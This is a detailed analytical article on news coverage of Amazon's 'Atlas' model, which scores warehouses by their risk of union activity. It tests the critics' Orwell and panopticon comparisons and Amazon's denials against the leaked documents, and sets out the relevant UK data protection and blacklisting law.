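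The source of "shocking revelation" is less certain. Novara Media's quotations from GMB's statement don't include it. It may have come from the union, since it resembles Fagan's earlier claim that the Channel 4 documentary would "shock millions" and TechRadar paired it with "Orwellian", but this is a guess based on style.

TechRadar's headline and summary brought GMB's criticism to readers of technology news, but they added no facts about how Atlas works and oversimplified the story. The summary reads "Amazon used an AI algorithm to collect data from workers around the world". However, Atlas scores data that Amazon has already gathered by other means, and some of the data, such as the local minimum wage, don't come from workers. The headline attributes the surveillance claim to Amazon's accusers, while the summary presents the data collection as a fact. They also omit Fagan's "if" about the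 UK, although the list of Tier 1 sites largely justifies the omission.

The word "revelation" fits the labour scores and tiers, but Amazon's interest in union activity was already known. Amnesty International's *Black Friday rush must not cost Amazon workers their health and safety* describes legal notices that Amazon sent to GMB staff in 2018 and 2019. The company attached screenshots of union members' social media profiles as evidence that they were planning demonstrations. Amnesty International wrote to Amazon twice in autumn 2020 about claims that the company tracked organising, and noted that it had not publicly disavowed them. GMB organiser Amanda Gearing had told the CAC that Amazon controlled its workforce through "algorithmic tracking and surveillance".

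Other employers have also tried to estimate the risk that workers would unionize. EPIC reports that Whole Foods, Amazon's grocery chain, used measures such as employee loyalty, racial identity and reported safety violations. HelloFresh, the meal-kit company, used AI to monitor workers' social media posts.

### How well the word fits

"Orwellian" comes from George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which the state watches people through screens in their homes, punishes them for disloyal thoughts, and gives its institutions names that hide what they do. People use the word for surveillance and thought control, and also for misleading names. Atlas fits the latter use better.

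Some evidence supports the comparison with surveillance. Amazon uses Atlas to judge a workforce's mood from comments, reactions and survey answers before anyone has acted. Breese's article includes a photograph of a screen that asks an American employee whether they agree that "I am optimistic about the future of AI at Amazon". Nothing shows that Amazon used the answers to this question in Atlas, but the photograph shows that the company asks about attitudes as well as working conditions. Amazon also treats signing a union card, which is lawful, as a "high severity" event.

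But Atlas scores warehouses, as Amazon emphasised in its reply, whereas the state in Orwell's novel watches particular people and then punishes them. No published part of the file shows the model producing a list of union supporters or recommending that managers discipline anyone. Many of the inputs are also mundane. Amazon can't judge a worker's loyalty from a thermometer reading, and anyone can read a public Reddit post. EPIC gives a more sinister example from American hospitals, where consultants hired to keep unions out compiled files on individual employees. They scored each person's union risk, recorded information about their family and finances, and labelled some of them "lazy" or "money-oriented".

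GMB's accusation of spying raises a similar difficulty. Workers who post on Voice of the Associate know that managers can read their comments, but Amazon kept quiet about using such comments to estimate the chance of a union. Hylton didn't know about this use, and presumably most of his colleagues didn't either. The screenshots attached to the legal notices of 2018 and 2019 are closer to spying in the ordinary sense, because they concerned people Amazon could name.

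The comparison to Orwell works best for Amazon's language. A worker would reasonably take "Voice of the Associate" to be a place to be heard, but Amazon uses it partly to find out where workers might turn to a union. "Labour Continuity Score" is a mild name for a measure of how likely people are to organise or strike. Novara Media adds that managers learn to listen to concerns without "over-sympathising", which makes the listening sound like a technique. But Amazon also calls unions a source of "threats" and "risk", which suggests it wasn't trying to disguise its opinion of them.

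Hylton's handheld scanner is probably the closest thing at Coventry to Orwell's screens. He had known for years that it records his individual activity from minute to minute and that Amazon uses the results to set his targets.

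## The panopticon critique in Truthout and Socialist Project

Jonathan Rosenblum opens his Truthout article by writing that the panopticon, an 18th-century prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate, "has become real in the 21st century" as the Amazon warehouse. He then compares Atlas to the "precrime" police in the film *Minority Report*, who arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. Both comparisons are partly apt for Amazon, but neither fits Atlas very well.

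He thinks nobody should be surprised that Amazon, which used technology to build a $2.7 trillion business, also uses it to discipline workers and defeat unions. With Atlas, he argues, the company has extended this to workers' "thoughts and behaviors". He suggests that the model's forecasts are the most valuable part, because they let rich owners head off a rebellion by low-paid staff. Anyone who has been through an anti-union campaign will recognise overbearing managers, he writes, but Atlas takes the spying "to an entirely new level".

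Under the headline, Truthout adds that the documents show how Amazon is "tracking workers' every move". The pages on Atlas don't show that. Rosenblum names only some of the inputs, and those he names don't include scanning speeds or workers' movements.

The Real News Network, Socialist Project and Resilience republished Rosenblum's Truthout article without adding any reporting, so a search can turn up what looks like four investigations. Resilience, which belongs to the non-profit Post Carbon Institute, published its copy on 13 October. The Real News Network and Resilience credit Truthout at the top of their copies. Socialist Project names only Rosenblum there, which makes its copy easier to mistake for separate work.

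### Rosenblum's stake

In an earlier Truthout article, from June 2026, Rosenblum wrote that he had spent a year and a half as a part-time Amazon delivery driver, so he is almost certainly the driver of the same name whom Redman interviewed in Coventry. Redman calls him an Amazon worker, which is slightly imprecise because a contractor employs him. Rosenblum considers the contractor a fair employer and blames Amazon, which sets the delivery times. The camera system in his van records whether he yawns, where he looks and whether he stops completely at stop signs. His first-hand knowledge of Amazon's surveillance comes from driving a van, not from working inside a warehouse.

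Jonathan Rosenblum is also a campaigner. His author page at The Nation describes him as a union organiser and mentions his 2025 book on how socialists beat Amazon. He wrote *Renewing Labor and Winning at Amazon* with Michael McQuarrie and Benjamin Fong, and Arizona State University's Center for Work and Democracy published the report in June. Fong heads the center's *Labor and Logistics* project, which looks for "seams", the places where pressure on a logistics company would give workers "real leverage".

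Anyone can check Rosenblum's account of the file against the online copy, so his background matters more for his interpretation. He wants American unions to spend far more on Amazon, which gives him a reason to present the company as an urgent danger.

### Bentham's prison and Foucault's reading of it

Jeremy Bentham, an English philosopher and social reformer, designed a prison called the panopticon, with cells in a ring around a central tower. A guard in the tower could look into any cell, but the inmates couldn't tell whether he was looking. The guard didn't have to watch hundreds of inmates at once, because people who might be observed at any moment must behave as if they always are. Bentham thought the plan would also suit factories, so it is reasonable to apply it to a warehouse.

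The French philosopher Michel Foucault used the panopticon in *Discipline and Punish* (1975) as a symbol of modern techniques of control. He argued that an inmate who knows he is visible, but can't check whether anyone is looking, begins to enforce the rules on himself. The guard then hardly needs to punish anyone, and the tower could be empty. *The Amazon Panopticon*, a 2021 report by Delfanti, Radovac and Walker for UNI Global Union, an international federation of service unions, quotes Foucault's description of the prisoner as an "object of information, never a subject in communication".

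Rosenblum's definition leaves most of this out. He mentions only a single officer who keeps discipline by watching all the prisoners. Atlas fits that loose definition, since someone at Amazon can open a spreadsheet and see which buildings have restive workers. It does not fit Foucault's, or did not until recently, because inmates have to know about the tower before they will discipline themselves. For most workers, Atlas was closer to covert surveillance. Hylton, the GMB member at Coventry, hadn't heard of it before this autumn.

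The panopticon image fits the scanners that track productivity much better, because everyone knows about them. Hylton had known about them for years. According to Delfanti and colleagues, the system behind the scanners also counts "time off task", including trips to the bathroom. Workers with too much of it can receive warnings, and some have reported that managers post the figures where the whole warehouse can see them.

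Galen Zavala Sherby, the delivery station worker who travelled to Coventry with Rosenblum, made the comparison several weeks before the Truthout article appeared. According to Redman, Zavala Sherby said that workers never know when someone is observing them and so behave as if someone always is. Actual punishment mattered less than "the constant threat of it". This is very close to Foucault's account of the panopticon. Unlike a guard in Bentham's tower, who can look in only one direction at a time, Amazon can record every scan by every worker. Workers can be sure that the company has the data, but they don't know whether a manager will act on it.

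Publicity could make Atlas more like the prison, because some workers will probably keep quiet once they know a complaint or an upvote may count towards a risk score. The reports that exposed the model could therefore increase the fear of surveillance that GMB described in its statement to Novara Media. Nobody has measured this effect, and it might be small, since some workers distrusted Amazon's questions long before they heard of Atlas. They answer the daily Connections questions after logging in, so they have no guarantee that Amazon won't link an answer to a name. Delfanti and colleagues quote an American worker who in 2017, before Amazon launched Connections, was "stunned" that 18 percent of respondents had not given a positive answer to an "obviously loaded question".

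Atlas would also work less well if workers kept quiet. Bentham wanted quiet, well-behaved inmates, but quiet workers would leave Amazon with only turnover figures, temperature readings and whatever managers happened to overhear. An employer trying to intimidate its staff would advertise such a model, but Amazon said little about it, as an employer that wanted accurate forecasts would have good reason to do.

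### Pre-crime

In *Minority Report*, psychics give the police the name of a person who will commit a murder, whereas Amazon gets a score for a building. The film comparison treats as one two practices that Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate in a paper on how employers use digital technology against organising workers. An employer can identify pro-union workers and make the workplace hostile enough to push them out. It can also use large data sets to predict where workers are most likely to unionise and aim its counter-campaign there. The published pages on Atlas describe this second practice, not a search for individuals.

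In practice, managers may be able to identify individual workers from building-level data with little effort. If Atlas shows that broken scanners are the main complaint at a small site, the manager can probably find out who complains about them most. Amazon separately trains managers to look for workers who influence their colleagues. But a manager would still have to identify the worker, and no one has yet produced an example of Atlas leading to this.

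Rosenblum's own example involves little prediction, because Amazon's spreadsheet recorded that "internal activists" were already organising at LDJ5, the Staten Island sorting centre. The Delta case also involves little prediction. Press recounts that Unifor's drive there became public in autumn 2023, months before Amazon's rapid response team arrived. The labour board later found that the union campaign was a factor in the decision to send the team, and that the team's "wellness checks" were meant to tell employees about the drive.

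The day after Unifor filed its second application for certification, in May 2024, an Amazon finance manager asked the head of the warehouse whether he needed more goods to process. "I need volumes," he replied. The two discussed sending another 400,000 units through Delta, which would get them fifty new hires. These are some of the best-documented steps Amazon has taken against a union at any site on the Atlas list, and all of them came after the workers' campaign was public. The public record doesn't contain a pre-crime case, in which Amazon sent a team to a Tier 2 warehouse where nobody had yet mentioned a union.

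In another way, the comparison is kinder to Amazon than Rosenblum intends. The police in the film are trying to prevent murders, so viewers mostly worry about whether they have the right person. But even if Atlas never made a mistake, Amazon would be using it to preempt the signing of union cards, which its workers have a legal right to do.

### An earlier risk score

Five years before Rosenblum's article, *The Amazon Panopticon*, by Delfanti and colleagues, described much of what he calls new. It applied the same panopticon image to Amazon's scanners, delivery apps and van cameras, and included a section on software for mapping union activity, which Amazon called the GeoSPatial Operating Console, or SPOC. In a leaked memo of February 2020, Amazon staff asked for money and employees to run SPOC. About half of the data sets in the memo concerned unions, including the presence of local branches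 and the flow of union grant money. SPOC also covered dangers such as severe weather and crime.

Delfanti and colleagues connect SPOC with a heat map that scored each Whole Foods store's risk of unionisation. The map used the racial make-up of the staff, which EPIC also mentions, along with charges filed with the National Labor Relations Board, poverty in the surrounding area, and survey answers on matters such as whether employees felt respected. Delfanti and colleagues write only that SPOC "appears" to have been running by April 2020, two months after the request for funding, so the map could have come from another system.

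Amazon had tried scoring individual sites before the Atlas data of 2024. In 2020 it also advertised for intelligence analysts to study "labour organizing threats against the company". The Atlas file adds detail about how such scoring works, including the text analysis, severity scores and tiers. It also shows that Amazon ranked warehouses in Canada and Britain, while the reports on SPOC and Whole Foods concerned the United States. No one has reported that Atlas uses racial diversity, the most disturbing of the Whole Foods measures.

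Some researchers already took this kind of forecasting for granted. The American Prospect (2025) interviewed one of them, Wiggin, about his study of how Amazon used its management software against a union drive. Wiggin said "we knew" that employers could generate "real-time unionization risk maps". He thought it more important that managers had turned everyday work devices and software into tools of coercion. "These algorithmic tools aren't just whips, they're also bazookas," he said. If Wiggin is right, the scanners used to direct workers to shelves may threaten a union more than the scores head office uses to track warehouse sentiment.

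### Fong on scripted empathy

Benjamin Fong's article, which Socialist Project also republished from Jacobin, covers the training pages that Rosenblum mostly doesn't discuss. Fong begins with the Ford Motor Company, which nearly ninety years ago kept a private security force to beat up union supporters. Amazon, he writes, instead uses "empathetic listening and fine-grained surveillance", which he thinks may work better than violence because they are so systematic.

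Fong notes how many ordinary routines Amazon treats as sources of information. These include all-hands meetings, short "standups" before a shift, managers' walks around the site known as "gembas", and even birthday parties, which count as an opportunity for feedback. He concedes that all this sounds innocuous, but writes that the purpose of the monitoring becomes clear on the next slide, which introduces the TIPS rules. The order of two slides is weak evidence of that purpose, because any course on employee relations might cover both feedback and unions. The Atlas pages are much better evidence, because Amazon describes there how it puts workers' comments into a model of labour risk.

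The main "fact" managers learn to pass on is that nothing a union promises is guaranteed. The main "opinion" is that Amazon values its direct relationship with employees, which they would lose if a union came to "speak for associates". Managers may also describe a union experience of their own or of someone they know, and Fong jokes that only a truly confused manager would choose a good one. Press adds that the slides tell managers without such a story not to invent one. The slides also encourage managers to learn workers' names, ask about their holidays and remember a daughter's soccer game. In a comment Press highlights, Fong calls the result "manipulative and mathematical".

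Fong's description suits Atlas better than the panopticon does. Foucault's prisoner cannot communicate, whereas Amazon wants its workers to talk and to feel that someone has listened. A worker might give away useful information because the manager seems kind, without feeling watched. The practice is also harder to condemn than a prison, because some managers who ask about a worker's daughter will sincerely want to know. Fong's objection depends on what Amazon does with the information, and his evidence for that comes partly from the company's record elsewhere. For example, Amazon cut its contract with Cornucopia Logistics, a delivery contractor in Queens, New York, when Cornucopia's workers tried to unionise.

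### What Rosenblum wants unions to do

Rosenblum proposes organising Amazon on a much larger scale. He set out the plan in June, before the press had used the name Atlas, so he was not responding to that model in particular. He argues that a strike at one warehouse achieves little because Amazon can send the packages through another, so unions should organise whole regions together. He highlights greater Los Angeles and the Inland Empire to its east, where most of the company's imported goods arrive, and the US Northeast, where a large share of its customers live.

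He estimates that American unions spend about $10 million a year on organising at Amazon and need to spend at least $100 million a year for a decade or more. The money would pay for thousands of organisers inside and outside the warehouses. Some would be "salts", activists who take a job to organise from within. He also wants unions to put proposals directly to voters, including a tax on robots, safety standards and a ban on contracting out delivery drivers.

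None of the proposals in the June article would limit the data Amazon collects. Rosenblum seems to expect that a union strong enough to win a contract could deal with surveillance too. If the panopticon comparison holds, this plan will be difficult, because workers who police themselves are hard to recruit. He admitted to Redman that there was "a certain amount of fear" but said that workers were also increasingly angry. Amazon's list partly supports him, since people at the Tier 1 sites were organising despite the scanners.

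The list that Press suggests unions use as a guide overlaps with Rosenblum's plan, because it includes Riverside and San Bernardino, in the Inland Empire, and several sites in New York and New Jersey. Part of the overlap only reflects where the Teamsters were already active. Amazon also knows that its opponents have the list.

### The missing defenders

Public defences of Atlas from outside Amazon are hard to find. The closest is a comment about SPOC in an article on the website of Rutgers University's management and labour relations school (SMLR) about the leaked memo. A former Amazon human resources manager, speaking anonymously, said the tool could help with risks unrelated to unions. For example, Amazon could reroute orders during a severe storm so that warehouse workers could stay at home. The former manager said Amazon could also use the tool to consider nearby unions' finances and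 how often their campaigns had led to contracts.

The point about storms is a weaker defence of Atlas, which Amazon calls a labour risk framework. A sceptic could make a better case by noting that large employers survey their staff and try to predict how many will quit, and few people compare that to a prison. If Amazon used Atlas to find overheated buildings and missing equipment, workers would benefit. Rosenblum could reply that Amazon ranks its sites by the likelihood of labour action, so a warehouse with terrible conditions could still get a good score if its workers showed no interest in organising.

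## Amazon's response, tested against the documents

Amazon has made only one known public statement about Atlas, to openDemocracy for Breese's article of 16 October 2026. An unnamed spokesperson rejected the description of the model as "individual employee monitoring or surveillance". The statement is mostly right about what Atlas scores. It is less convincing about where the data come from, and it omits most of what Amazon tells its managers about the model's purpose.

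### Replies from June to October

Amazon first commented on the training material on 1 June, when Sagan quoted its spokesperson Brad Glasser in The Logic. Glasser said that Amazon "has followed the law" and would continue to do so. He called it "a perfectly legal practice to talk openly, candidly and respectfully" about unions, and said that a decision against union representation deserved as much protection as one in favour. In his view, "working directly together is the best answer for our employees". Sagan's article also described Amazon's charts of risky sites, but it quoted nothing from Glasser about them.

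Glasser's statement that Amazon "has followed the law" is hard to reconcile with the British Columbia board's rulings. By June, the board had ruled against the company over its hiring at Delta and the withheld pay rise. Glasser may have been restating Amazon's legal position, since the company was still challenging the certification in court. The word "candidly" is also odd, because managers work from a script.

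Sagan also asked about specific passages, including one on "informal leaders", the workers who influence their colleagues. Glasser did not answer directly, but said employees had "a legally protected right to discuss the union with each other". They do, but Amazon's advice was about managers using informal leaders to pass on facts about the union. A worker who opposes a union has the right to argue against it, but if a manager has picked her out and supplied the arguments, she is passing on Amazon's message, and her colleagues may not realise it.

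Truthout asked Amazon about Atlas in September and got no reply, so Rosenblum's article of 30 September appeared without the company's side. The headline and summary of Collins's TechRadar article of 8 October don't include a reply either. By 16 October Amazon had answered openDemocracy, making three claims:

- Atlas covers "site/building level activity only".
- The company doesn't track any individual's "opinions, affiliations or union membership", or any "personal data".
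- Amazon doesn't use Atlas to monitor dissent, but to understand "where associates need more support" and to address the issues they raise.

Novara Media repeated the statement three days later but left out "personal data", the broadest part of the denial. It also paraphrased Amazon as denying that it used Atlas to counter union activity, whereas openDemocracy reported only a denial about monitoring dissent. "Dissent" is vague enough that a company could sincerely deny monitoring it while using a model to forecast union drives. No published quotation from Amazon denies that Atlas forecasts union drives.

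Whether Atlas monitors workers depends on what it scores, whose data Amazon puts into it, and what the company does with the results. Much of the coverage treats these as a single question. A model that scores only buildings could still draw on everything the people inside them write. A company could also keep a record on every worker and use it only to schedule safety training.

### What Atlas scores

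The reporting supports Amazon's statement that Atlas works at the level of the site. Every labour score, tier and monthly trend that reporters have described applies to a warehouse or another building. The spreadsheet entries that Press describes name organisations, such as the Teamsters, rather than people, so a manager would learn very little from them about which workers to punish.

The word "only" is more doubtful. Amazon tells managers that Atlas allows a "deep dive into the worker population driving the discussion". A manager couldn't do that with just one number for each building, so the phrase suggests that managers can look at a smaller group, perhaps a night shift or a packing department. None of the published passages gives a minimum size for such a group, which matters because it would be easy to single someone out among five workers but difficult among 300.

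Amazon's description of Atlas also refers to "internal or external labour threats". External threats are presumably unions and other outside groups. Internal ones are probably employees who organise, since Amazon wrote "Internal Activists" beside its air hub in San Bernardino. Whoever made that entry must have known that the activists worked there, and may have known their names, even though the spreadsheet doesn't appear to include them.

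So the score belongs to a building, as Amazon says, but managers can probably use Atlas to examine smaller groups within it.

### Whose data Amazon uses

Amazon can calculate a figure for a site from individual records without tracking any individual. For example, it can work out a warehouse's average length of service from each employee's start date, and few people would call that surveillance.

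Comments could be handled the same way. Suppose 40 people at a warehouse with 1,000 workers write about broken scanners and 200 others upvote them. A model could measure the strength of the complaint from those two counts alone, so Amazon could delete every name before counting without changing the score. If Atlas works like this, the company can truthfully say that the model does not track any one person's opinions. The opinions would still have come from individual workers, most of whom were presumably trying to get something fixed, not to contribute to a forecast of labour unrest. No published passage explains whether Amazon removes the names.

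The claim about union membership is harder to defend because Amazon records card signing as a "high severity" event. Its own training material refers to a "membership card or form", so the company knows that signing a card can be a step towards joining. Amazon could therefore keep a record of people joining without keeping a list of union members. A union has no reason to show its cards to the employer during a drive, so managers would have to see someone signing, overhear a conversation or hear about it from another worker. They might record only that cards were circulating in the break room on Tuesday night, or they might include a name.

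The rest of the training conflicts more clearly with the statement about opinions. According to Press, employee relations staff are supposed to find out whether workers are willing to listen to "Amazon's philosophy and the facts about unions". Fong reports that managers learn not to focus on employees "who will never change their mind". Both instructions require someone to judge what a particular worker thinks. At Delta, the managers Amazon brought in from elsewhere "pulsed" workers one at a time, which presumably meant sounding them out.

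Amazon might reply that its managers don't store these judgements, or that the judgements never reach Atlas, and either could be true. But in openDemocracy's account, the spokesperson was describing what the company does, not just what the model does. The claim is plausible if it applies only to Atlas, but for Amazon as a whole it holds only if "track" means keeping a written record.

The same problem affects "personal data". Amazon logs every item that Garfield Hylton scans at Coventry, so it can't mean that it collects no personal data. The spokesperson must have meant that Atlas doesn't use any. Leaving aside how data protection law defines the term, the truth of that claim depends on whether the comments and event records include names or other identifying details when they reach the model.

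In Europe, Amazon has drawn a similar distinction between measuring work and measuring people. Li Andersson, a member of the European Parliament, toured warehouses in Mönchengladbach, Dortmund and Katowice with a parliamentary delegation in autumn 2026. In *Wie überwacht Amazon seine Beschäftigten?*, an article written with Johannes Anttila, Andersson (2026) recounts that managers called complaints about surveillance, algorithmic management and rising productivity targets a misunderstanding. They said that Amazon measured work processes, certainly not individual employees, and that if someone fell behind, it was naturally a supervisor's job to help.

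The last part of that answer undermines the rest, because a supervisor can't help a worker who has fallen behind without knowing who it is. The managers were talking about productivity, not Atlas, but their answer shows why the distinction between sites and individuals is more believable for Atlas than for Amazon's other systems. Atlas can score a building without identifying who wrote a comment, but a system that shows supervisors which workers are slow has to identify those workers.

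### Support for workers or a defence against unions

There is some evidence for the spokesperson's remark about support. Amazon's spreadsheet lists complaints, such as missing equipment, that a manager could fix within weeks. Amazon was also frank about morale internally. In its summary of Voice of the Associate comments, which Press quotes, it wrote that bad treatment by process assistants contributed to "a toxic workplace environment". Amazon would have chosen milder words if it had only wanted to reassure its executives.

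But some of the inputs, such as the distance to another workplace with union activity, make little sense in a tool for finding workers who need help. Workers at a comfortable, well-run warehouse don't need more support because people at a nearby workplace have started signing union cards, although they may be more likely to sign cards themselves. Injuries, indoor temperatures and complaints about equipment do belong in such a tool. Earlier strikes are a borderline case, since they can point to grievances that Amazon never resolved.

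Amazon's wording also suggests that it did not design Atlas mainly to support workers. It calls Atlas a "labour risk framework" for evaluating "labour union targets" and "threats", among other things. "Labour union targets" more naturally means sites that unions are targeting than unions that Amazon is targeting, but even on that reading, Amazon is using the model to follow where unions are active. If the model were mainly meant to support workers, it would be strange for Amazon to describe their unions as a threat and never mention this in its reply.

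Some of the vocabulary has an innocent explanation. Large companies routinely list anything that might disrupt their business as a risk, and Amnesty International noted in 2020 that Amazon's annual reports included labour unions and works councils among the risks to its international operations. An employee relations specialist might write "labour risk" out of habit, as a colleague in finance writes "currency risk". This convention makes the word "risk" less sinister, but the listing also confirms that Amazon regards unions as something to guard against.

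Amazon's account is compatible with its critics', because fixing complaints is one way to keep a union out. Press quotes Fong's view that Amazon collects feedback partly "to gauge the temperature of labor unrest", and "partly" seems right. The spokesperson's reply is therefore more incomplete than false. Amazon could have strengthened it with an example of a problem that Atlas found and the company fixed, but the published quotations don't include one.

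Amazon has given much the same support explanation before, for sending its Rapid Response Team to Delta in 2024, but the labour board found that the union drive was a factor. The board was judging the team's actions, not the model that ranks sites, though Delta was on the Tier 1 list.

### Headlines about individual workers

Novara Media's article opens by accusing Amazon of using AI to "track employees and rank how likely they are to form ...". Many readers will picture a list of employees in order of risk. The article later explains, correctly, that Atlas scores warehouses. The headline, about predicting "Whether Workers Will Join Unions", is more ambiguous. "Workers" could mean a whole workforce, but joining a union is an individual decision, so the headline is easy to read as a claim about individual forecasts.

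The technology site Gadget Review used almost the same phrase. In *Amazon's Secret 'Atlas' AI*, de Boer promises to explain how Amazon predicts "Whether Workers Will Join Unions", while according to the article's summary, the system "scores warehouse union risk". Neither outlet seems to have misunderstood the model, but their headlines are less precise than the accompanying text.

Truthout's headline for Rosenblum's article is less misleading on this point. The phrase "Spy on Its Workers" describes how Amazon gets its information and doesn't imply that each worker has a score. Only the line below the headline, about "tracking workers' every move", suggests individual surveillance.

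It was easy to describe the ranking accurately as one of buildings. Breese's page title says that Amazon uses AI to "monitor union risk in UK warehouses", and a photo caption on Fong's article in Jacobin says that the company "ranks its warehouses by risk of labor activity". The caption also says that Amazon tracks workers' sentiment from month to month, which many readers would find troubling enough without any suggestion of personal scores.

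The exaggerated claim that Atlas scores individual employees helps Amazon, because the company can deny it and the known contents of the file support the denial. It is much harder to explain why a tool for supporting workers records the signing of union cards. The October statement responds to the claim about scoring and, at least in the parts that openDemocracy published, doesn't mention cards, Reddit or Voice of the Associate.

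### What Amazon said in 2020

Amazon faced similar accusations in autumn 2020, after three disclosures in about two months. One was the leaked memo about SPOC, the software for mapping union activity and other risks. The American technology site Recode reported that the 11-page memo proposed combining data from the employee relations team and two of Amazon's intelligence groups. One suggested use was a "Union Relationship Map", which the memo did not explain.

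Amazon's spokesperson Jaci Anderson told Recode that the company respected employees' right to join or not join a union "without fear of retaliation, intimidation or harassment". Anderson had earlier said that SPOC monitored all kinds of external activity affecting employees' safety and well-being, such as bad weather and power cuts, and did not single out unions. That was partly true, but the data sets also included safety incidents and mandatory overtime, which are internal matters, and Amazon itself decides when overtime is mandatory.

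The second disclosure was a pair of job advertisements for intelligence analysts who would research "labor organizing threats against the company". Recode dates the advertisements to August 2020 and Amnesty International to September. Amazon took them down after heavy criticism and said that posting them had been an error. This could mean that Amazon never wanted such analysts, that someone described a real job badly, or that the company regretted advertising it in public. Amazon still used the word "threats" in the Atlas material, which contains site data from 2024.

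The third disclosure came from Vice News, which obtained internal documents showing that Amazon had secretly monitored workers' private Facebook groups, partly to find out about planned strikes and protests. Amnesty International's statement on all three disclosures includes Amazon's responses about the memo and the advertisements but none about the Facebook groups. Atlas looks less intrusive than the Facebook monitoring because anyone can read a public Reddit forum, while people in a private group have reason to expect that their employer isn't there. In both cases, though, Amazon was using conversations outside work to anticipate labour action.

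Amazon defended the memo and the training file differently. Amnesty International noted that the company would not comment on whether the SPOC memo was genuine. Amazon could hardly cast doubt on the training documents, because it had handed them over itself in a legal case in 2026. Anderson had also defended SPOC by pointing to storms and power cuts. That defence would not work for something Amazon calls a "labour risk framework", and the spokesperson in October relied instead on the difference between buildings and individuals.

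Amazon's preference for dealing with workers directly has not changed. Anderson spoke in 2020 of "daily conversations with each associate", Glasser said much the same in June 2026, and managers in Germany and Poland repeated it to Andersson when the delegation asked why Amazon refused to bargain with unions. There is no reason to think the preference is insincere, but it doesn't weaken the critics' view of Atlas, because a company that would rather not deal with unions has an obvious use for a model that shows where one might appear.

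In 2020, some Amazon office staff feared that the company was quietly monitoring discussions that could lead to organising. Recode reported that they found the SPOC memo while investigating an unfamiliar email address, linked to the employee relations team, that subscribed to dozens of internal mailing lists about worker issues and diversity. Rebecca Givan, a labour professor at Rutgers University, advised employees to assume that "everything that they're writing is feeding the algorithm". "Everything" was probably too strong, but by 2024 Amazon was telling managers in Canada that it fed comments from Voice of the Associate into Atlas.

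## What lawyers, regulators and politicians said

Michael Newman, a partner at the London law firm Leigh Day, appears to be the only lawyer who has commented publicly on Atlas. Amazon tells its managers that a higher labour score is "better", and Newman told Breese that this "makes it clear that they think the union is bad". He added that the documents were "a very different story" from Amazon's earlier assurances that it doesn't try to stop workers joining a union. In his published comments he doesn't accuse Amazon of breaking the law.

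Amazon calls a calm warehouse "better" and treats the signing of union cards as a "high severity" event. The first could reflect only a fear of strikes, rather than any opinion of unions, but the second makes Newman's reading more natural. That reading is also unsurprising, because Amazon openly prefers to deal with workers directly.

Newman's remark about a "different story" is more serious because it concerns what Amazon does as well as what it thinks of unions. The file makes it harder to believe that Amazon dislikes unions but still leaves its staff to decide for themselves, because the tiers help it decide where to act. However, nothing published from the file shows that Amazon acted on a score at Coventry or Sutton Coldfield.

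Evidence of motive is not enough to prove a breach of the law. British law allows a manager to write in an email that a union would be a disaster for the site. If he then cuts the overtime of a woman who has joined the union, the email helps her prove his motive, but she has a case only because she lost the overtime. New protections for strikers also require both a motive and a detriment. Parallel Parliament's *Implementing the Employment Rights Act* (2026) explains that the Employment Rights Act 2025 prohibits certain "detriments" if an employer's "sole or main purpose" is to penalise, deter or prevent official industrial action. In February the government was planning to consult on whether to ban every kind of detriment or only those on a list.

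Newman's interpretation of the scale would help a worker prove Amazon's purpose, but nobody has yet identified a British worker whom Amazon treated worse because of Atlas.

### Politicians and regulators

There is no known statement on Atlas from any British MP or minister, the UK Information Commissioner, any Canadian federal or provincial politician, any member of the US Congress or any labour regulator. The British Columbia board has ruled only that Unifor couldn't use the training documents in one set of complaints.

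Before the Atlas reports, British MPs had asked Amazon about monitoring. Amazon's Stuart Morgan told the House of Commons committee that the company measures employees' performance but does "not monitor their movements in the building". He was talking about productivity, so his answer neither confirms nor contradicts what the file shows about workers' comments.

### Data protection and blacklists in Britain

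The UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, gives extra protection to personal data that reveal trade union membership. An employer needs a specific legal ground to use such data, such as the worker's explicit consent or an obligation under employment law. Amazon would need one of these grounds to record that a named packer at Coventry had joined GMB, but not to use a labour score for the whole warehouse, because that score isn't about any identifiable person.

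A worker's comment on Voice of the Associate is personal data if Amazon can link it to the person who wrote it. Deleting the name takes the comment outside data protection law only if nobody can reasonably restore the link. EPIC lists four American companies, Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile and Chevron, that used an AI tool to gauge the mood of employees' messages. The tool could also identify otherwise anonymous employees. If Amazon can trace comments in the same way, they remain personal data even though the final score is for a whole building. Removing the names is also a use of personal data, so Amazon's claim that it handles none would have to be true of that step too.

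Even if the comments are personal data, most probably don't reveal union membership. A complaint about broken scanners could come from a union member, an opponent of the union or someone with no opinion on it. Amazon would come closer to processing the protected category of data if it used comments to infer which individuals had joined the union.

A British complaint would therefore have a better chance under the ordinary data protection rules. An employer must tell workers what it uses their data for, and it generally can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. If Amazon put British workers' comments into Atlas and told them only that it wanted to improve their workplace, it could have difficulty defending that use. Amazon could reply that the law is more lenient about producing aggregate statistics, as long as the employer doesn't use them to make decisions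 about particular people.

Garfield Hylton, the GMB member at Coventry, could test part of this himself. Like anyone in Britain, he can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about him and an explanation of how it uses that data. Amazon would have to say whether it had used his comments in Atlas in a form that still identified him. If it said it had used only anonymous totals, the Information Commissioner could check.

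The Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon accused of ‘systemic disregard for EU privacy laws’* (2024) reports that the French data protection authority fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in a case about detailed records of individual workers' scanner activity. That case is a better precedent for a complaint about Hylton's scanner than for one about a score that covers his whole warehouse.

British blacklisting regulations from 2010 prohibit lists of people who belong to unions or take part in union activities, compiled to help employers discriminate. Amazon's list of Tier 1 sites contains warehouses rather than people, so it isn't a blacklist in this sense. A list of the "internal activists" at a British site could be one if Amazon compiled it to treat them worse, but no such list has surfaced.

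The Employment Rights Act 2025 will widen the ban. According to Brightmine's *Strengthening of blacklisting protections*, it will also cover:

- lists that predictive technology creates
- lists that someone prepares without discriminatory intent but an employer then uses to discriminate
- lists compiled by third parties

A ranking of buildings would probably still fall outside the ban, although the part about predictive technology sounds as if Parliament had Atlas in mind. Such a ranking doesn't identify individual people whom an employer could refuse to hire or give worse shifts. The change would matter more if Amazon used comments to predict which workers were likely to support a union.

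The part about intent could affect Amazon even if no prediction were involved. For example, a manager might list the union members who complained about broken scanners, intending to invite them to a meeting. If a colleague later used that list to decide whose shifts to cut, the manager's innocent purpose would no longer protect the company.

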